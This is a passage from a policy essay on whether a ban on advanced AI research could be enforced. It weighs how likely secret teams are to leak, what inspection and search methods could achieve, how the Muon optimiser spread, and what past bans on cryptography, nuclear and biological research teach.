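The formula assumes that each person decides independently. But teams quarrel, and one member's doubts can spread to the others, or the others can press that member to keep quiet. The formula also assumes that the risk is constant, whereas people are probably most likely to talk when they leave, lose money or fall out with the leader. Finally, it assumes that team members are no more loyal than other people. Someone choosing four collaborators can pick close friends, so the true figure for a small team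 may be well below 14%. Finding 200 people that way is much harder, though a state can screen them. If screening cut p to 0.1%, a project of 200 would have a 45% chance of being exposed within three years, instead of being almost certain to be exposed.

Other people may notice the work too. If each of the five has a partner who knows about it and is just as likely to talk, the chance of exposure rises from 14% to 26%.

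The best-known attempt to measure p comes from the physicist David Robert Grimes, in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (2016). He wanted to know whether a huge conspiracy, such as a faked moon landing, could stay secret. He estimated leak rates from three real scandals:

- the US National Security Agency's mass surveillance, which Edward Snowden revealed after about six years
- the Tuskegee study, in which American health officials left black men with syphilis untreated
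- unreliable forensic work at the FBI

His lowest estimate was about four leaks per million person-years. At that rate, a secret shared by 2,500 people would have about a 5% chance of leaking within five years. His estimate from the FBI case, which involved only about 500 people, was about 60 times higher.

| Team size, over three years | p = 1% (illustration) | p = 0.025% (Grimes, FBI case) | p = 0.0004% (Grimes, lowest) |
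|---|---|---|---|
| 3 people | 9% | 0.2% | 0.004% |
| 5 people | 14% | 0.4% | 0.006% |
| 20 people | 45% | 1.5% | 0.02% |
| 200 people | 99.8% | 14% | 0.2% |

If Grimes's rates applied to AI research, whistleblowers would rarely expose even a project of 200 people, but there are good reasons to doubt that the rates apply. For the surveillance case he counted 30,000 people, roughly the agency's whole workforce, most of whom probably knew nothing about the programme. Counting them makes leaks look rarer than they are among people who know the secret. The Tuskegee study was hardly secret, since its doctors published results in medical journals for decades. His choice of cases has the opposite effect. All three secrets came out, and leaving out secrets that nobody discovered makes leaks look too common. Insiders in the three cases also weren't offered a large reward and immunity. His figures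 are a reason not to assume that big secrets always leak, but they are of little use for predicting how often small teams' secrets would.

Recent events at AI companies are no better a guide. Several employees resigned publicly from Anthropic and OpenAI in 2026 and criticised how their employers were handling the risks. Their resignations show that people inside large, well-known companies will speak out, sometimes at real personal sacrifice. But these people criticised legal work, had not committed a crime themselves, and could expect journalists to listen. Someone who exposed four friends would have none of these advantages.

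### What could inspectors do without waiting for a tip?

If nobody comes forward, investigators can look for people who know something. Scher places intelligence gathering directly after whistleblowers. He suggests that agencies watch for people renting chips or hiring researchers, and talk to those close to likely violators. He admits that AI research looks harder to find than past weapons programmes. The other methods differ in whom they can reach and what investigators must already know.

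| Method | Whom it can reach | What investigators need first |
|---|---|---|
| Interviews | Staff of established companies, and former staff who have moved elsewhere; state researchers only if their government cooperates | A list of names |
| Polygraphs | The same people, and officials likely to know of a state project | A list of names, and preferably a specific event to ask about |
| Undercover operations | Rogue researchers, or people working for a state, who seek help from strangers | An idea of where they look for recruits or chips |
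| Embedded auditors | Established companies | The company's address |
| Search warrants | Rogue researchers and companies | Evidence about a particular person or place |
| Challenge inspections | States hiding a project | A location, and usually a government willing to make an accusation |

Interviewing AI researchers would be cheap. It would take 40 inspectors, each doing 250 interviews a year, to speak twice a year to each of the 5,000 technical staff at the top AI companies. Covering all 70,000 people who attend the leading conferences at the same rate would take 560 inspectors. These workloads are invented, but they suggest that cost is not the main obstacle. An inspector would first ask what the person has worked on since the ban began, then compare the answers with those of colleagues. To hide a project, a company would have to get many people to learn the same false story. Three friends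 working in secret would have much less to coordinate, and they might not be on the inspectors' interview list.

Interviews work less well when a government controls the interviewees. Scher suggests that a researcher's own country might oversee the interview to prevent misconduct by the inspectors, but that would also make it dangerous for the researcher to confess. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the UN Security Council authorised weapons inspectors to interview scientists in private and to take them and their families abroad. Few scientists agreed to speak without an official or a tape recorder in the room, and the inspectors held no interviews abroad. Iraq turned out to have no active programme to build weapons of mass destruction, but the inspectors could not settle the question through interviews. Two rival countries checking on each other's AI researchers could face the same problem.

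A reliable lie detector would make interviews far more useful. The CIA and the National Security Agency require their staff to take polygraph tests, which record signs of stress such as sweating and changes in breathing. The US National Research Council reviewed the evidence in *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003). It found that polygraphs did much better than chance, though far from perfectly, when examiners asked about a specific event and the subjects had not been trained to beat the test. It considered them much less suitable for screening large numbers of people who were not under suspicion.

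The council illustrated the problem with a hypothetical group of 10,000 employees, ten of whom are spies. A test strict enough to catch eight of the spies would also fail about 1,600 innocent people. A more lenient test would fail only about 40 innocent people but catch just two spies. Polygraphs would therefore have the same weakness as the automated screens of publication and employment records. Scher argues that even an unreliable signal could prompt further investigation. That is reasonable when a tip has already narrowed the search to a few people, but using polygraphs as a first step would put many honest researchers under suspicion.

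Undercover officers can reach people who would never agree to an interview. An officer might pose as a researcher looking for collaborators, or as a chip owner who doesn't ask questions. Police already run such operations against drug dealers, terrorists and people who buy materials for weapons of mass destruction. Suppose one in 20 of the strangers willing to join a forbidden project is an undercover officer. A project that recruits 20 strangers then has a 64% chance of hiring at least one officer, while three old friends who already own a server face no such risk because they don't need to recruit anyone. Undercover operations can still hinder small teams, because fear of hiring an officer would discourage them from growing or asking someone with a bigger cluster for help. Officers would need to avoid talking people into crimes they would never otherwise have attempted.

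Auditors inside companies would be best placed to observe the research, and there is good precedent for permanent inspectors. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has kept resident inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. Andersson Sundén and colleagues describe another arrangement, under a 1987 treaty that banned certain nuclear missiles. Thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory in Votkinsk for 13 years and checked every truck that left, while Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. This worked partly because it is hard to move a missile out of a factory unnoticed. An employee can leave an AI company having memorized a forbidden method, so an auditor would have to monitor the research itself.

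Inspectors would have to understand AI research to audit it. Inspectors at the IAEA and the body that enforces the chemical weapons ban earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, according to Andersson Sundén and colleagues, so AI companies could easily hire away anyone good enough to audit them. The chemical weapons body also limits staff to seven years, so it already loses experienced people.

Governments have begun to move towards outside auditing of AI companies, though not to enforce a research ban. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX agreed to hire external safety auditors by the end of December 2026. The commitment is voluntary and sets no date for the auditors to finish their work. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes a draft bill in Congress, the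 SAFE AI Act, that would go further by placing government evaluators inside AI companies, though most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months. Auditors based inside a large company could help its employees report wrongdoing, because employees could talk to them in person, but they would have no contact with a team that had never registered.

### What happens after a tip?

A good tip would let police search a small team's homes and computers. Scher points out that research is difficult and that researchers benefit from writing down their ideas and results, so a search may find notes, code and experiment logs. A surprise search is much more useful than an announced visit, which would give the team time to delete everything. Within a cooperative country, such searches are ordinary police work. For searches across borders, Scher suggests that an international judge, appointed with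 the host country's consent, could approve the warrant. That would guard against a government that protects its own researchers, as long as nobody warned the researchers first.

States suspected of running a secret project themselves are much harder to search. The strongest precedent is the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, which lets any member demand a short-notice "challenge inspection" of any site in another member's territory. The accused state has no right to refuse, and the convention's Executive Council can stop an inspection only by a three-quarters vote. But the accused state can take up to 108 hours after the inspectors reach the country to let them into the site. It could easily wipe a server in that time, though it might not be able to clear out a chemical plant.

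No country has ever used this right. Andersson Sundén and colleagues explain that governments are reluctant to make the accusation when the suspected violator has a powerful ally. An accuser also risks embarrassment if the inspectors find nothing, and may have to reveal how it learned about the site. Under the chemical convention, an inspection goes ahead unless enough members object. The draft AI treaty would make inspections even harder to start, because either the United States or China could block one alone.

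Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose that unusual patterns in computing should trigger inspections automatically, so that nobody has to make an accusation. This could work for a large hidden data centre, but eight chips in an office produce no unusual pattern, so inspecting a small site would still depend on an informant. Acting on a tip can endanger the informant in a small team. If police raid a team of three, the other two will probably guess who talked, while the members of a 200-person project may never find out.

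## Can a discovery be kept from spreading once it is made?

A police raid may come after a secret team has finished its work. Officers can seize the server and the notes, but the researchers still know the method, and so does anyone they have told. Governments would then have to stop those people from spreading it further. The training method Muon is a good example for judging how hard that is, because it began as small-compute research and most steps in its spread have a public date.

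### How Muon spread

Muon is an optimiser, the rule that adjusts a model's parameters as it trains. Most of the parameters sit in large grids of numbers called matrices. The standard optimiser, AdamW, adjusts each number separately, whereas Muon treats the grid as a whole. The raw correction for a grid combines many patterns of change, and a few strong patterns usually swamp the others. Muon brings them all to roughly the same strength, so that the model also learns from the weak ones. It does this by applying one formula five times, where *s* is the strength of a pattern:

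s → 3.4445s − 4.7750s³ + 2.0315s⁵

Two patterns that start at strengths of 1 and 0.1 end at about 0.70 and 0.71. The formula works on the whole grid at once, so it adds less than 1% to the computation in a typical training run.

Keller Jordan posted the definition of Muon, an optimiser, on X on 4 October 2024. On 15 October, Muon set a record in the NanoGPT speedrun by raising training speed 35%. The next 12 records, set by seven researchers, all used Muon. In December, Jordan and his collaborators explained the method on his personal website, and *Muon* (Jordan, Jin and colleagues, 2024) made the code public. Jordan never wrote a formal paper. *Muon in Modded NanoGPT* (Srivastava, 2025) quotes his reason: "I only trust speedruns." Good-looking results in a paper don't tell him whether an optimiser works.

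Two months after the blog post, the Chinese company Moonshot showed how to use Muon in larger models. *Muon is Scalable for LLM Training* (Liu, Su and colleagues, 2025) found that Muon's gains faded as models grew, partly because some parameters became too large. Moonshot's researchers shrank the parameters slightly at every step and matched the size of each update to the shape of its matrix. With both changes, Muon needed about 52% of the compute that AdamW did.

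Moonshot noticed that parameter values grew too large in a model with 800 million parameters, trained on 100 billion fragments of text. Training takes about six operations per parameter per fragment, so each run used 4.8 × 10^20 FLOP, which eight H100s could complete in under two days. A small secret team could have found and fixed this problem. Moonshot then used the improved method to train a larger run, Moonlight, which took about 10^23 FLOP and would have required a year on the same eight chips.

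Much larger models followed. PyTorch, the project behind the free software that most AI researchers use, lists Moonshot's Kimi K2 (1 trillion parameters), Zhipu AI's GLM-5 (744 billion) and DeepSeek-V4 (1.6 trillion).

| Date | Step | What outsiders could see | Could it have happened in private? |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Jordan posts the definition and Muon sets a speedrun record | Post, code and contest logs | Yes, on one server |
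| December 2024 | Jordan and collaborators explain the method | Blog post | A secret team would skip this step |
| February 2025 | Moonshot adapts Muon to larger models | Technical report, code and finished model | The small tests, yes; the final model would need a larger cluster or about a year |
| July 2025 | Moonshot releases Kimi K2 | Technical report and model | Only with a large cluster, but a company could hide which optimiser it used |
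| 2026 | GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V4 use Muon | Technical reports and models | As for Kimi K2 |
| By August 2026 | Jordan works at OpenAI | His job | His employer is public, but what he tells colleagues is not |

Muon went from a contest on eight chips to a trillion-parameter model in nine months. The Simons Foundation's *How Flatiron Institute Mathematicians Helped Make AI More Efficient* credits outside mathematicians with making Muon's central calculation more efficient. Researchers are still improving Muon on small hardware. For example, *Accelerating Muon with Spectral Residual Correction* (2026) tests a new variant on eight H100s.

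The size of Muon's advantage is less certain than its popularity suggests. In 2025 Wen and colleagues tuned rival optimisers more carefully and found that the advantage of the family of optimisers that includes Muon shrank from about 1.4-fold in models with 100 million parameters to 1.1-fold at 1.2 billion. However, *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (2026) reports that Muon matched or beat AdamW in models of up to 72 billion parameters. A company with its own cluster can compare the optimisers itself.

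The process took nine months and faced no barriers, because everyone involved wanted Muon to spread. A ban would have removed the contest, the blog post and the free code, but it could not have removed the 15 or so lines of code at the centre of the method.

### How much has to travel?

A new method can spread through papers, code, conversation and people changing jobs. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), at the research organisation RAND, asked 20 experts how somebody might steal such methods from an AI company. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, which reports the results, lists 44 ways. The experts thought even thieves with few resources could pose a serious risk by exploiting talkative employees or recruiting insiders.

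Stealing a finished model is harder than stealing an algorithm because the thief has to copy all the model's parameters. At one byte each, Kimi K2's trillion parameters fill a terabyte, and a company can watch its network for a transfer of that size. The core code of Muon, a training algorithm, takes up less than a thousand bytes, about a billionth as much. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found no strong link between how valuable a method is and how easy it is to guard. Participants in their workshop said that the central idea of the Transformer could leak in an overheard phone call or a chat at a party.

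A paper carries the most information, since it explains the method and reports tests against the alternatives. It is also the easiest to find by monitoring publications. Code may come with no explanation, but people can use it without understanding it. Anyone can install Muon with one command. PyTorch now includes it, with settings for Jordan's and Moonshot's ways of scaling the updates.

In conversation, people usually pass on only the idea and perhaps the news that it works. That news can be more useful than the idea. Researchers have proposed many replacements for AdamW over the past decade, and Michael Crawshaw, a mathematician quoted by the Simons Foundation, calls the result a "giant graveyard of algorithms that nobody uses". A listener with a server could test one rumoured idea in a day, but would need months to test a hundred. If a ban kept the evidence secret, a leaked idea would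 be much less useful, even though people would still remember it.

A researcher who changes jobs takes along the idea, the evidence for it and a memory of what failed. Such moves are common. Kahn and Goldman (2026) report that three founding members of the start-up Thinking Machines Lab left in January 2026 to return to OpenAI. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that confidentiality agreements can restrict what employees disclose but can't stop them from using their general expertise in their next job.

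### What a sentence leaves out

A discovery is easier to contain if people need more than a short description to use it. In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) make this argument about nuclear weapons. They distinguish explicit knowledge, which people can write down, from tacit knowledge, which people learn by practice or from someone who already has the skill. They argue that if weapon designers stopped working and trained no successors, the world would partly lose the ability to make nuclear weapons. A later government would have to reinvent much of the craft, even if it had the old documents.

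The physicists of the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, underestimated this craft. In a summary for The Independent, MacKenzie and Spinardi recount that Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller not to join the Los Alamos laboratory because designing the bomb would be too easy. The laboratory eventually employed several thousand people, many of whom did engineering work that the physicists had not expected.

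Later programmes started with much more information and still took years. *Notes on Dark Sun* quotes a Soviet physicist who found about 10,000 pages of reports, mostly secret American ones, in the safes of Soviet intelligence after the war. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949. Britain, some of whose scientists had worked at Los Alamos, took from January 1947 to October 1952 to test its own.

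The Nth Country experiment seems to suggest the opposite. In 1964 the American weapons laboratory at Livermore hired young physicists with no weapons experience and asked them to design a nuclear bomb using only public sources. Wellerstein (2012), in *Re-examining the The Nth Country Experiment (1967)*, says the experiment began with two physicists, both recently out of graduate school. According to the National Security Archive (2025), a research group that obtains declassified documents, they produced a credible design within three years. The participants later said they had learned that their device would have been about as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb.

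In a critique quoted by the Nuclear Museum, two reviewers at the time, Eby and Germain, reported that the laboratory's more detailed calculations disagreed with some of the team's results. The censored report doesn't show how serious the disagreement was.

The experiment is compatible with MacKenzie and Spinardi's argument because its organisers excluded engineering and manufacture. According to a document released by the National Security Archive, they wanted to study only the weapon's invention and design. A few capable people could work out the physics on paper, but they did not have to build anything.

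For AI, the gap between design and use is much smaller. Someone who types in Muon's code has a working optimiser, and can find out within an hour whether it improves a small model. Most of the tacit knowledge is about larger runs, such as which small-scale results to trust and how to stop a long run from breaking down. NVIDIA describes several problems with using Muon in large runs. Muon needs the whole matrix to calculate an update, but large clusters split each matrix among many chips, so the chips have to exchange more data. Its calculations can also become unstable at the low numerical precision that developers use to save time.

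NVIDIA then put its solutions into free software, so other companies no longer have to work them out. Settings spread just as easily. *MeqMuon* (2026) lists the constant that controls the size of Muon's updates as 0.2 in Moonlight and Kimi K2 and 0.18 in DeepSeek-V4. DeepSeek may have tuned the value itself, though it had little need to.

A ban would make this kind of sharing illegal, so each secret group would have to solve the same engineering problems alone, which would slow scale-up considerably. But the ban would do little to stop one small team from copying another's small-scale result, or from using it to improve an open-weight model on its own server.

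### Would somebody else find it anyway?

Even if the authorities reach the discoverers in time and everyone keeps quiet, another team may make the same discovery. Ogburn and Thomas published a list of 148 such cases in 1922, including calculus and the telephone. Such lists show that independent discovery is common, but not that it is inevitable, because they leave out discoveries that only one person ever made.

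Outsiders independently rediscovered public-key cryptography within about six years, even though its first discoverers kept it secret. Older ciphers required two people to share a secret key before they could exchange messages. Public-key cryptography removes that requirement, because each person can publish one key for locking messages and keep a second key private for unlocking them. James Ellis, who worked for the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, realised in 1970 that this was possible, and his colleague Clifford Cocks found a practical method in 1973. GCHQ kept both results secret until 1997, without a leak. But in 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman, two researchers in California, independently published the idea, and in 1977 three researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) found essentially the same method as Cocks.

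Muon also has predecessors. In 2015, Carlson and colleagues evened out the strengths of the patterns in an update, using a slower calculation than Muon's. In 2022, Tuddenham and colleagues tried a method very close to Muon but found that a well-tuned older method beat it. In 2024, Bernstein and Newhouse recommended the faster calculation that Jordan then used. Liu and colleagues note that other researchers were working on the two problems Moonshot's improvements addressed at about the same time.

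If Muon had not been published in 2024, somebody else would probably have found it within a few years. But its predecessors had been public for up to nine years with little effect, because they were slow or had not beaten the standard methods in a convincing test. A government that suppressed the convincing test of Muon might have delayed its adoption by years, even though the idea was already in print.

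The number of teams looking for a method also matters. Suppose each team has a 5% chance of finding it in a given year. With 50 teams, the chance that at least one finds it within a year is 92%. With five teams, it is 23%, and the average wait is more than four years. These figures are invented, but they illustrate why containment would be nearly useless while research is legal and could help somewhat under a ban that most people obeyed.

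A competitor's success can shorten the search for the method behind it. OpenAI announced its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024 and hid most of the model's reasoning from users. Four months later, DeepSeek published a comparable model, R1, and described how it was trained. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite reasoning models as an example of an idea that outsiders can easily notice and reconstruct. A subtle training trick like Muon leaves far less evidence in the finished model. Discoveries that make training cheaper are therefore easier to contain than those that give a model an obvious new ability.

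### What has the law managed to hold back?

The United States has tried several ways of restricting technical ideas. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists secrecy orders on inventions, the "born secret" rule for nuclear weapons, censorship before publication, and export controls as possible precedents for protecting AI methods. It leaves open what governments could do about a method that is already public.

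Export controls on cryptography are the closest parallel to a ban on AI methods, because they applied to algorithms and code. American law treated encryption as a weapon, so sending it abroad without a licence was a crime. In 1977 a National Security Agency employee wrote to warn an engineering society that speakers at a coming conference might break these rules. Hellman spoke anyway. The MIT researchers stopped mailing copies of their paper for several months while the university took legal advice, then sent them to readers around the world.

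In 1991 Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a free program that gave ordinary people strong encryption, and copies soon appeared abroad. Federal officials investigated him for three years and closed the case in 1996 without charges. US export controls applied to encryption software but not to printed books, so supporters published PGP's source code as a book. Volunteers in Europe scanned the pages and rebuilt the program.

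Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, challenged the rules in court because he needed a licence to publish an encryption program he had written. A federal judge ruled in 1996 that source code is speech protected by the US constitution. An appeals panel agreed in 1999, but the court withdrew that decision to hear the case again. The government relaxed most of the controls in January 2000, and the Supreme Court never decided the question. A US ban on publishing AI code could therefore be challenged on the same grounds, but Bernstein's case doesn't prove that courts would strike it down.

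The controls did affect companies. For much of the 1990s, American firms sold foreign customers web browsers with deliberately weak encryption. A firm with products, customers and lawyers had to comply, even though a hobbyist could download stronger encryption. Similarly, a law could probably keep a forbidden AI method out of commercial models long after private individuals had obtained it.

The born-secret rule is much stricter. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, information about nuclear weapon design is secret from the moment someone thinks of it, even if that person has never seen a government document. The Nth Country physicists needed security clearances because the law would classify whatever they came up with. A similar rule for AI would cover the three researchers with eight H100s as soon as they had their idea.

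The rule's main test in court came in 1979, when the magazine *The Progressive* planned an article on how hydrogen bombs work. Its author, Howard Morland, had relied on unclassified sources and interviews. The government sued to stop the article, which confirmed that it contained valuable information, and a judge blocked publication in March. In September a newspaper printed a letter by another amateur that contained similar information, and the government dropped the case. *The Progressive* published the article in November, after a delay of about eight months. No higher court ruled on whether the rule was constitutional.

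The US government can also order an inventor who applies for a patent to keep the invention secret, under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951. About 6,000 orders were in force in the early 2020s, according to Patent Office figures collected by the Federation of American Scientists, and the office issues roughly a hundred new ones a year. Most cover inventions that the government paid for, so the inventors already had reason to cooperate. In 1978 the government imposed an order on George Davida, a computer scientist in Wisconsin who had applied to patent an encryption device, and withdrew it within a few months after protests. Inventors who never apply for a patent avoid the system, as Muon's developers did by putting their code online.

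Governments would also have to decide whom to tell about a suppressed method. Inspectors can't search a company's code for a method they don't know about, so each of them would need a list of forbidden techniques. If ten people know a method and each has a 1% chance a year of leaking it, the chance that it leaks within ten years is 63%. The draft treaty avoids this problem by using a list of approved techniques, because reviewers can reject anything not on it without knowing the secret methods.

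### How do companies and states hold on to what their staff know?

AI companies mostly treat new methods as trade secrets. *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains that this has become the usual legal protection for algorithms because copyright and patents protect them poorly. Trade secret protection ends once the information is public or easy to work out. A company could have claimed Muon as a trade secret in September 2024, but not after Jordan's post made it public.

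Recent cases suggest that the law works best when someone copies files, which a court can then examine. A researcher who remembers one formula leaves no such files. In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted a former Google engineer of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. He had uploaded more than a thousand confidential files about Google's AI chips and data centres to a personal account, which left investigators with plenty of evidence. In August 2025 Elon Musk's xAI sued a former engineer, accusing him of taking confidential files before he moved to OpenAI. It sued OpenAI the following month. In February 2026 a judge dismissed the complaint against OpenAI because it did not adequately allege that OpenAI itself had done anything wrong, but she let xAI revise it.

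Employers can avoid having to prove theft by having staff agree not to join a rival for a set period after they leave. California, where many of the leading companies are based, doesn't enforce these non-compete agreements. Britain does if they are reasonable, and *Business Insider* reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind was paying some staff there to stay out of work for up to a year. Chinese law allows up to two years, provided the employer pays compensation. A year is a long time for a method that competitors may find independently in six months, but it only briefly delays the spread of a discovery that would stay valuable for a decade.

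China has also restricted travel. In early 2025 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the authorities had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States, partly for fear they would reveal confidential information. *The Information* reported soon afterwards that some DeepSeek employees could not travel abroad freely because the company held their passports. In March 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that China had barred two founders of the AI start-up Manus from leaving while regulators examined its sale to Meta.

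Travel limits can stop a researcher from taking a job abroad, but not from sending messages, publishing code or meeting foreigners at home. DeepSeek has continued to publish detailed reports on its models, so the restrictions in its case may be intended mainly to keep valuable people in the country.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues set out five levels of security, each designed to stop a more capable thief than the last. The first two are ordinary good practice. The top two call for isolated buildings shielded against electronic eavesdropping, government-style vetting, and limits on researchers' travel and communication. Companies would divide up the work so that few people knew a whole method. The team expects this to hamper research more than guarding a finished model would, because employees would have to be careful about what they said as well as which files they copied.

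All of these measures depend on an employer that wants to keep the secret. Three independent researchers may want to publish their method or sell it. Vetting and secure buildings would help a government that had taken charge of a discovery, but the discoverers would already have had time to share it.

### What is a delay worth?

Even poorly kept secrets usually take time to get out. Mansfield surveyed 100 American manufacturers in 1985 and found that competitors usually learned the details of a new product or process within about a year. There seems to be no comparable study of AI companies. The lag between competing companies' models is only a rough substitute, because a competitor can also catch up by independent discovery, by learning from the leading model's answers or by buying more chips. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* reports that DeepSeek estimated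 its V4 model was three to six months behind the best models when it came out in 2026.

Supporters of a ban can reply that a delay is valuable even if every secret eventually gets out, because a treaty is supposed to gain time. Scher and colleagues estimate that the United States could gain about six months by pausing alone before a Chinese company caught up, and that a pause by both countries without global enforcement might last a couple of years. If containment added even one year, governments could use it to find more hidden chips or learn more about making advanced AI safe.

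How much time containment gains depends on whether discoveries build on one another. Suppose the compute needed to train a given model falls threefold a year and containment holds every discovery back by exactly one year. After five years, the compute needed would have fallen by a factor of 81 instead of 243. Containment gains that year only once, because progress then continues at the old pace.

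If each discovery depends on the one before, the delays add up. In a chain of five, if each team after the first waits a year to learn of the previous result, the last discovery arrives four years late. Muon's history looks more like a chain. Jordan relied on earlier mathematics, speedrunners improved his code, Moonshot adapted it for large models, and the mathematicians credited by the Simons Foundation then refined its main calculation. Secret teams that couldn't read one another's work would each have had to do all of this themselves.

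*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026), which models how quickly developers with small budgets catch up with rich ones, allows for the same effect. If leading companies kept more of their methods secret, the others could stay behind much longer. In the model, they would still catch up eventually, as long as some progress was still shared.

If the United States suppressed an American discovery under a treaty with China, a few American officials would still know the method, and China would have to trust them not to use it. Sharing the method with Chinese inspectors might reassure China, but it would give a rival government the discovery that the secrecy was meant to contain.

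## How have earlier bans on research fared?

The controls on cryptography and nuclear secrets mainly restricted what people could do with their discoveries. Governments and scientists have also tried to stop certain research altogether, mostly in biology, where, as in AI, a small laboratory can do important work.

### The Soviet programme that employed 65,000 people

The Soviet Union began the largest known violation of such a ban soon after signing it. The Biological Weapons Convention, which countries signed in 1972 and which took effect in 1975, forbids states to develop, produce or stockpile biological weapons, but it has no inspectors. In 1973 and 1974, Soviet leaders set up Biopreparat, a network of supposedly civilian laboratories and factories that worked on weapons based on diseases such as anthrax, plague and smallpox. In *Nuclear blindness*, Davis (1999) estimates that Biopreparat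 employed at least 50,000 people at 52 sites, and that military facilities employed another 15,000. Civilian work served as cover but never made up much more than 15% of the activity at any site.

*The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) traces the program's expansion partly to scientists who wanted money. Soviet biology lagged far behind the West's, and Yuri Ovchinnikov, an influential chemist, wanted to catch up in genetic engineering. He reportedly said that the Communist Party would not pay for ten new medicines but would fully support one weapon. Soviet officials also distrusted the United States' 1969 announcement that it was giving up biological weapons. The KGB told Biopreparat's scientists that the Americans were still developing them. Biopreparat's directors probably knew this was false, but without inspections the staff had no way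 to check. If nobody could verify an AI research ban, any government could likewise tell its researchers that the other side was cheating.

Most staff in the Soviet biological weapons programme did not know what their work was for, according to Zilinskas (2006), *The Anti-Plague System and the Soviet Biological Warfare Program*. Outsiders were told that an institute did civilian research, and those who learned more were told that it was developing defences against biological attack. At one virus institute with 4,200 employees, only about 30 had clearance to know that the work was for weapons, though one senior scientist thought everyone must have guessed. Far fewer people may therefore have been able to expose the programme than worked in it.

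An accident nearly exposed the Soviet biological weapons programme in 1979, when anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments were suspicious, but Davis recalls that a senior British official described the threat from biological weapons as nebulous. The proof came ten years later, when Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, sought asylum at the British embassy in Paris. He described a programme ten times larger than British or American intelligence had estimated, according to the Federation of American Scientists.

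Britain and the United States complained privately in May 1990, and their experts first visited Biopreparat sites in January 1991. Soviet leaders kept denying everything. Russian President Boris Yeltsin admitted the violation in 1992 and ordered the work to stop. Another defector that year, Biopreparat's former deputy director Ken Alibek, gave the West much more detail. The main military laboratories have stayed closed to outsiders.

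A programme of 65,000 people stayed hidden for about 15 years, which suggests that a team of five would be hard to find. But secrecy was easier in the Soviet Union, a closed country that controlled its scientists' travel, and the convention gave nobody the right to inspect laboratories. Iraq is a better test of inspections.

### What inspectors missed in Iraq

Iraq joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1969 and promised not to build nuclear weapons. IAEA inspectors visited its main nuclear centre, Tuwaitha, about twice a year to check the material Iraq had declared. During the 1980s, several thousand people worked on a secret bomb programme, some of them in other buildings at Tuwaitha that the inspectors had no right to enter. One of their methods used huge magnets to separate the kind of uranium needed for a bomb. The United States had used the same method in the Second World War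 and then dropped it as inefficient, so Western analysts were not looking for it. Inspectors enforcing an AI ban could similarly miss research on abandoned methods if they searched only for improvements to today's methods.

Iraq's secret enrichment work was discovered because Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991, and the UN Security Council then gave inspectors the right to go almost anywhere. An Iraqi defector told American officials about the magnets used in the work. In June inspectors photographed trucks carrying the magnets away while Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots, and in July Iraq admitted to the work. The IAEA responded in 1997 with a stronger model agreement, which lets inspectors visit more places and ask about research that doesn't involve nuclear material.

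Iraq's biological weapons programme was smaller and took much longer to find, although inspectors had the same sweeping powers. Iraq later said the programme began in 1974. According to Davis, a group of biologists was working inside a chemical weapons complex by 1984, and Iraq set up a factory at Al-Hakam in 1988 to make anthrax and botulinum toxin. Inspectors visited Al-Hakam in 1991, and Iraq told them the factory made animal feed. They later traced purchases of tens of tonnes of nutrients for growing bacteria, far more than Iraq's hospitals needed. Iraq admitted in July 1995 that it had made biological weapons agents. It admitted putting them into bombs and missiles only after the official in charge of its weapons programmes, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, defected that August.

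Inspectors took about three months to uncover the defeated country's main nuclear effort and four years to uncover its biological one. The nutrient purchases helped them find the biological effort because a weapons factory needs supplies in bulk, whereas a team that has already bought its eight chips needs only electricity.

### The pauses that scientists accepted

Scientists have followed some research bans closely, especially when they helped to write them. In July 1974 a committee led by the Stanford biologist Paul Berg asked researchers everywhere to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which is genetic material spliced from different organisms. The committee feared that altered bacteria might spread harmful genes. The pause was voluntary and lasted until February 1975, when about 150 people met at Asilomar in California and agreed on safety rules. Cook-Deegan's *Do Research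 Moratoria Work?* reports that nobody is known to have broken the pause.

Violations came later, under the formal rules that the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) adopted for research it funded. In early 1977 two young researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, copied rat genes using a carrier that an NIH committee had approved but the NIH director had not yet certified. One of them, Axel Ullrich, had heard of the approval by telephone and apparently misunderstood the difference. He learned in February that the carrier was not certified, but the laboratory kept the bacteria until 19 March, when he destroyed them. He then repeated the work with a permitted carrier. His bosses announced the result in May without mentioning the breach, and a reporter for *Science* revealed it in September. The university and the NIH both investigated, but no one was punished. In 1995 a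 judge in a patent case questioned the findings of both investigations, citing facts that neither had uncovered.

The Harvard biologist Charles Thomas was a more encouraging case. He called the dangers of recombinant DNA imaginary and complained openly about the rules. When an environmental group found that the NIH had no signed agreement for his experiments, investigators interviewed his laboratory staff, and none of them said he had broken the rules. He was cleared, but his recombinant DNA grants were frozen for five months. His case suggests that people who disagree with a research ban may still obey it, and that they are the first to be suspected of breaking it.

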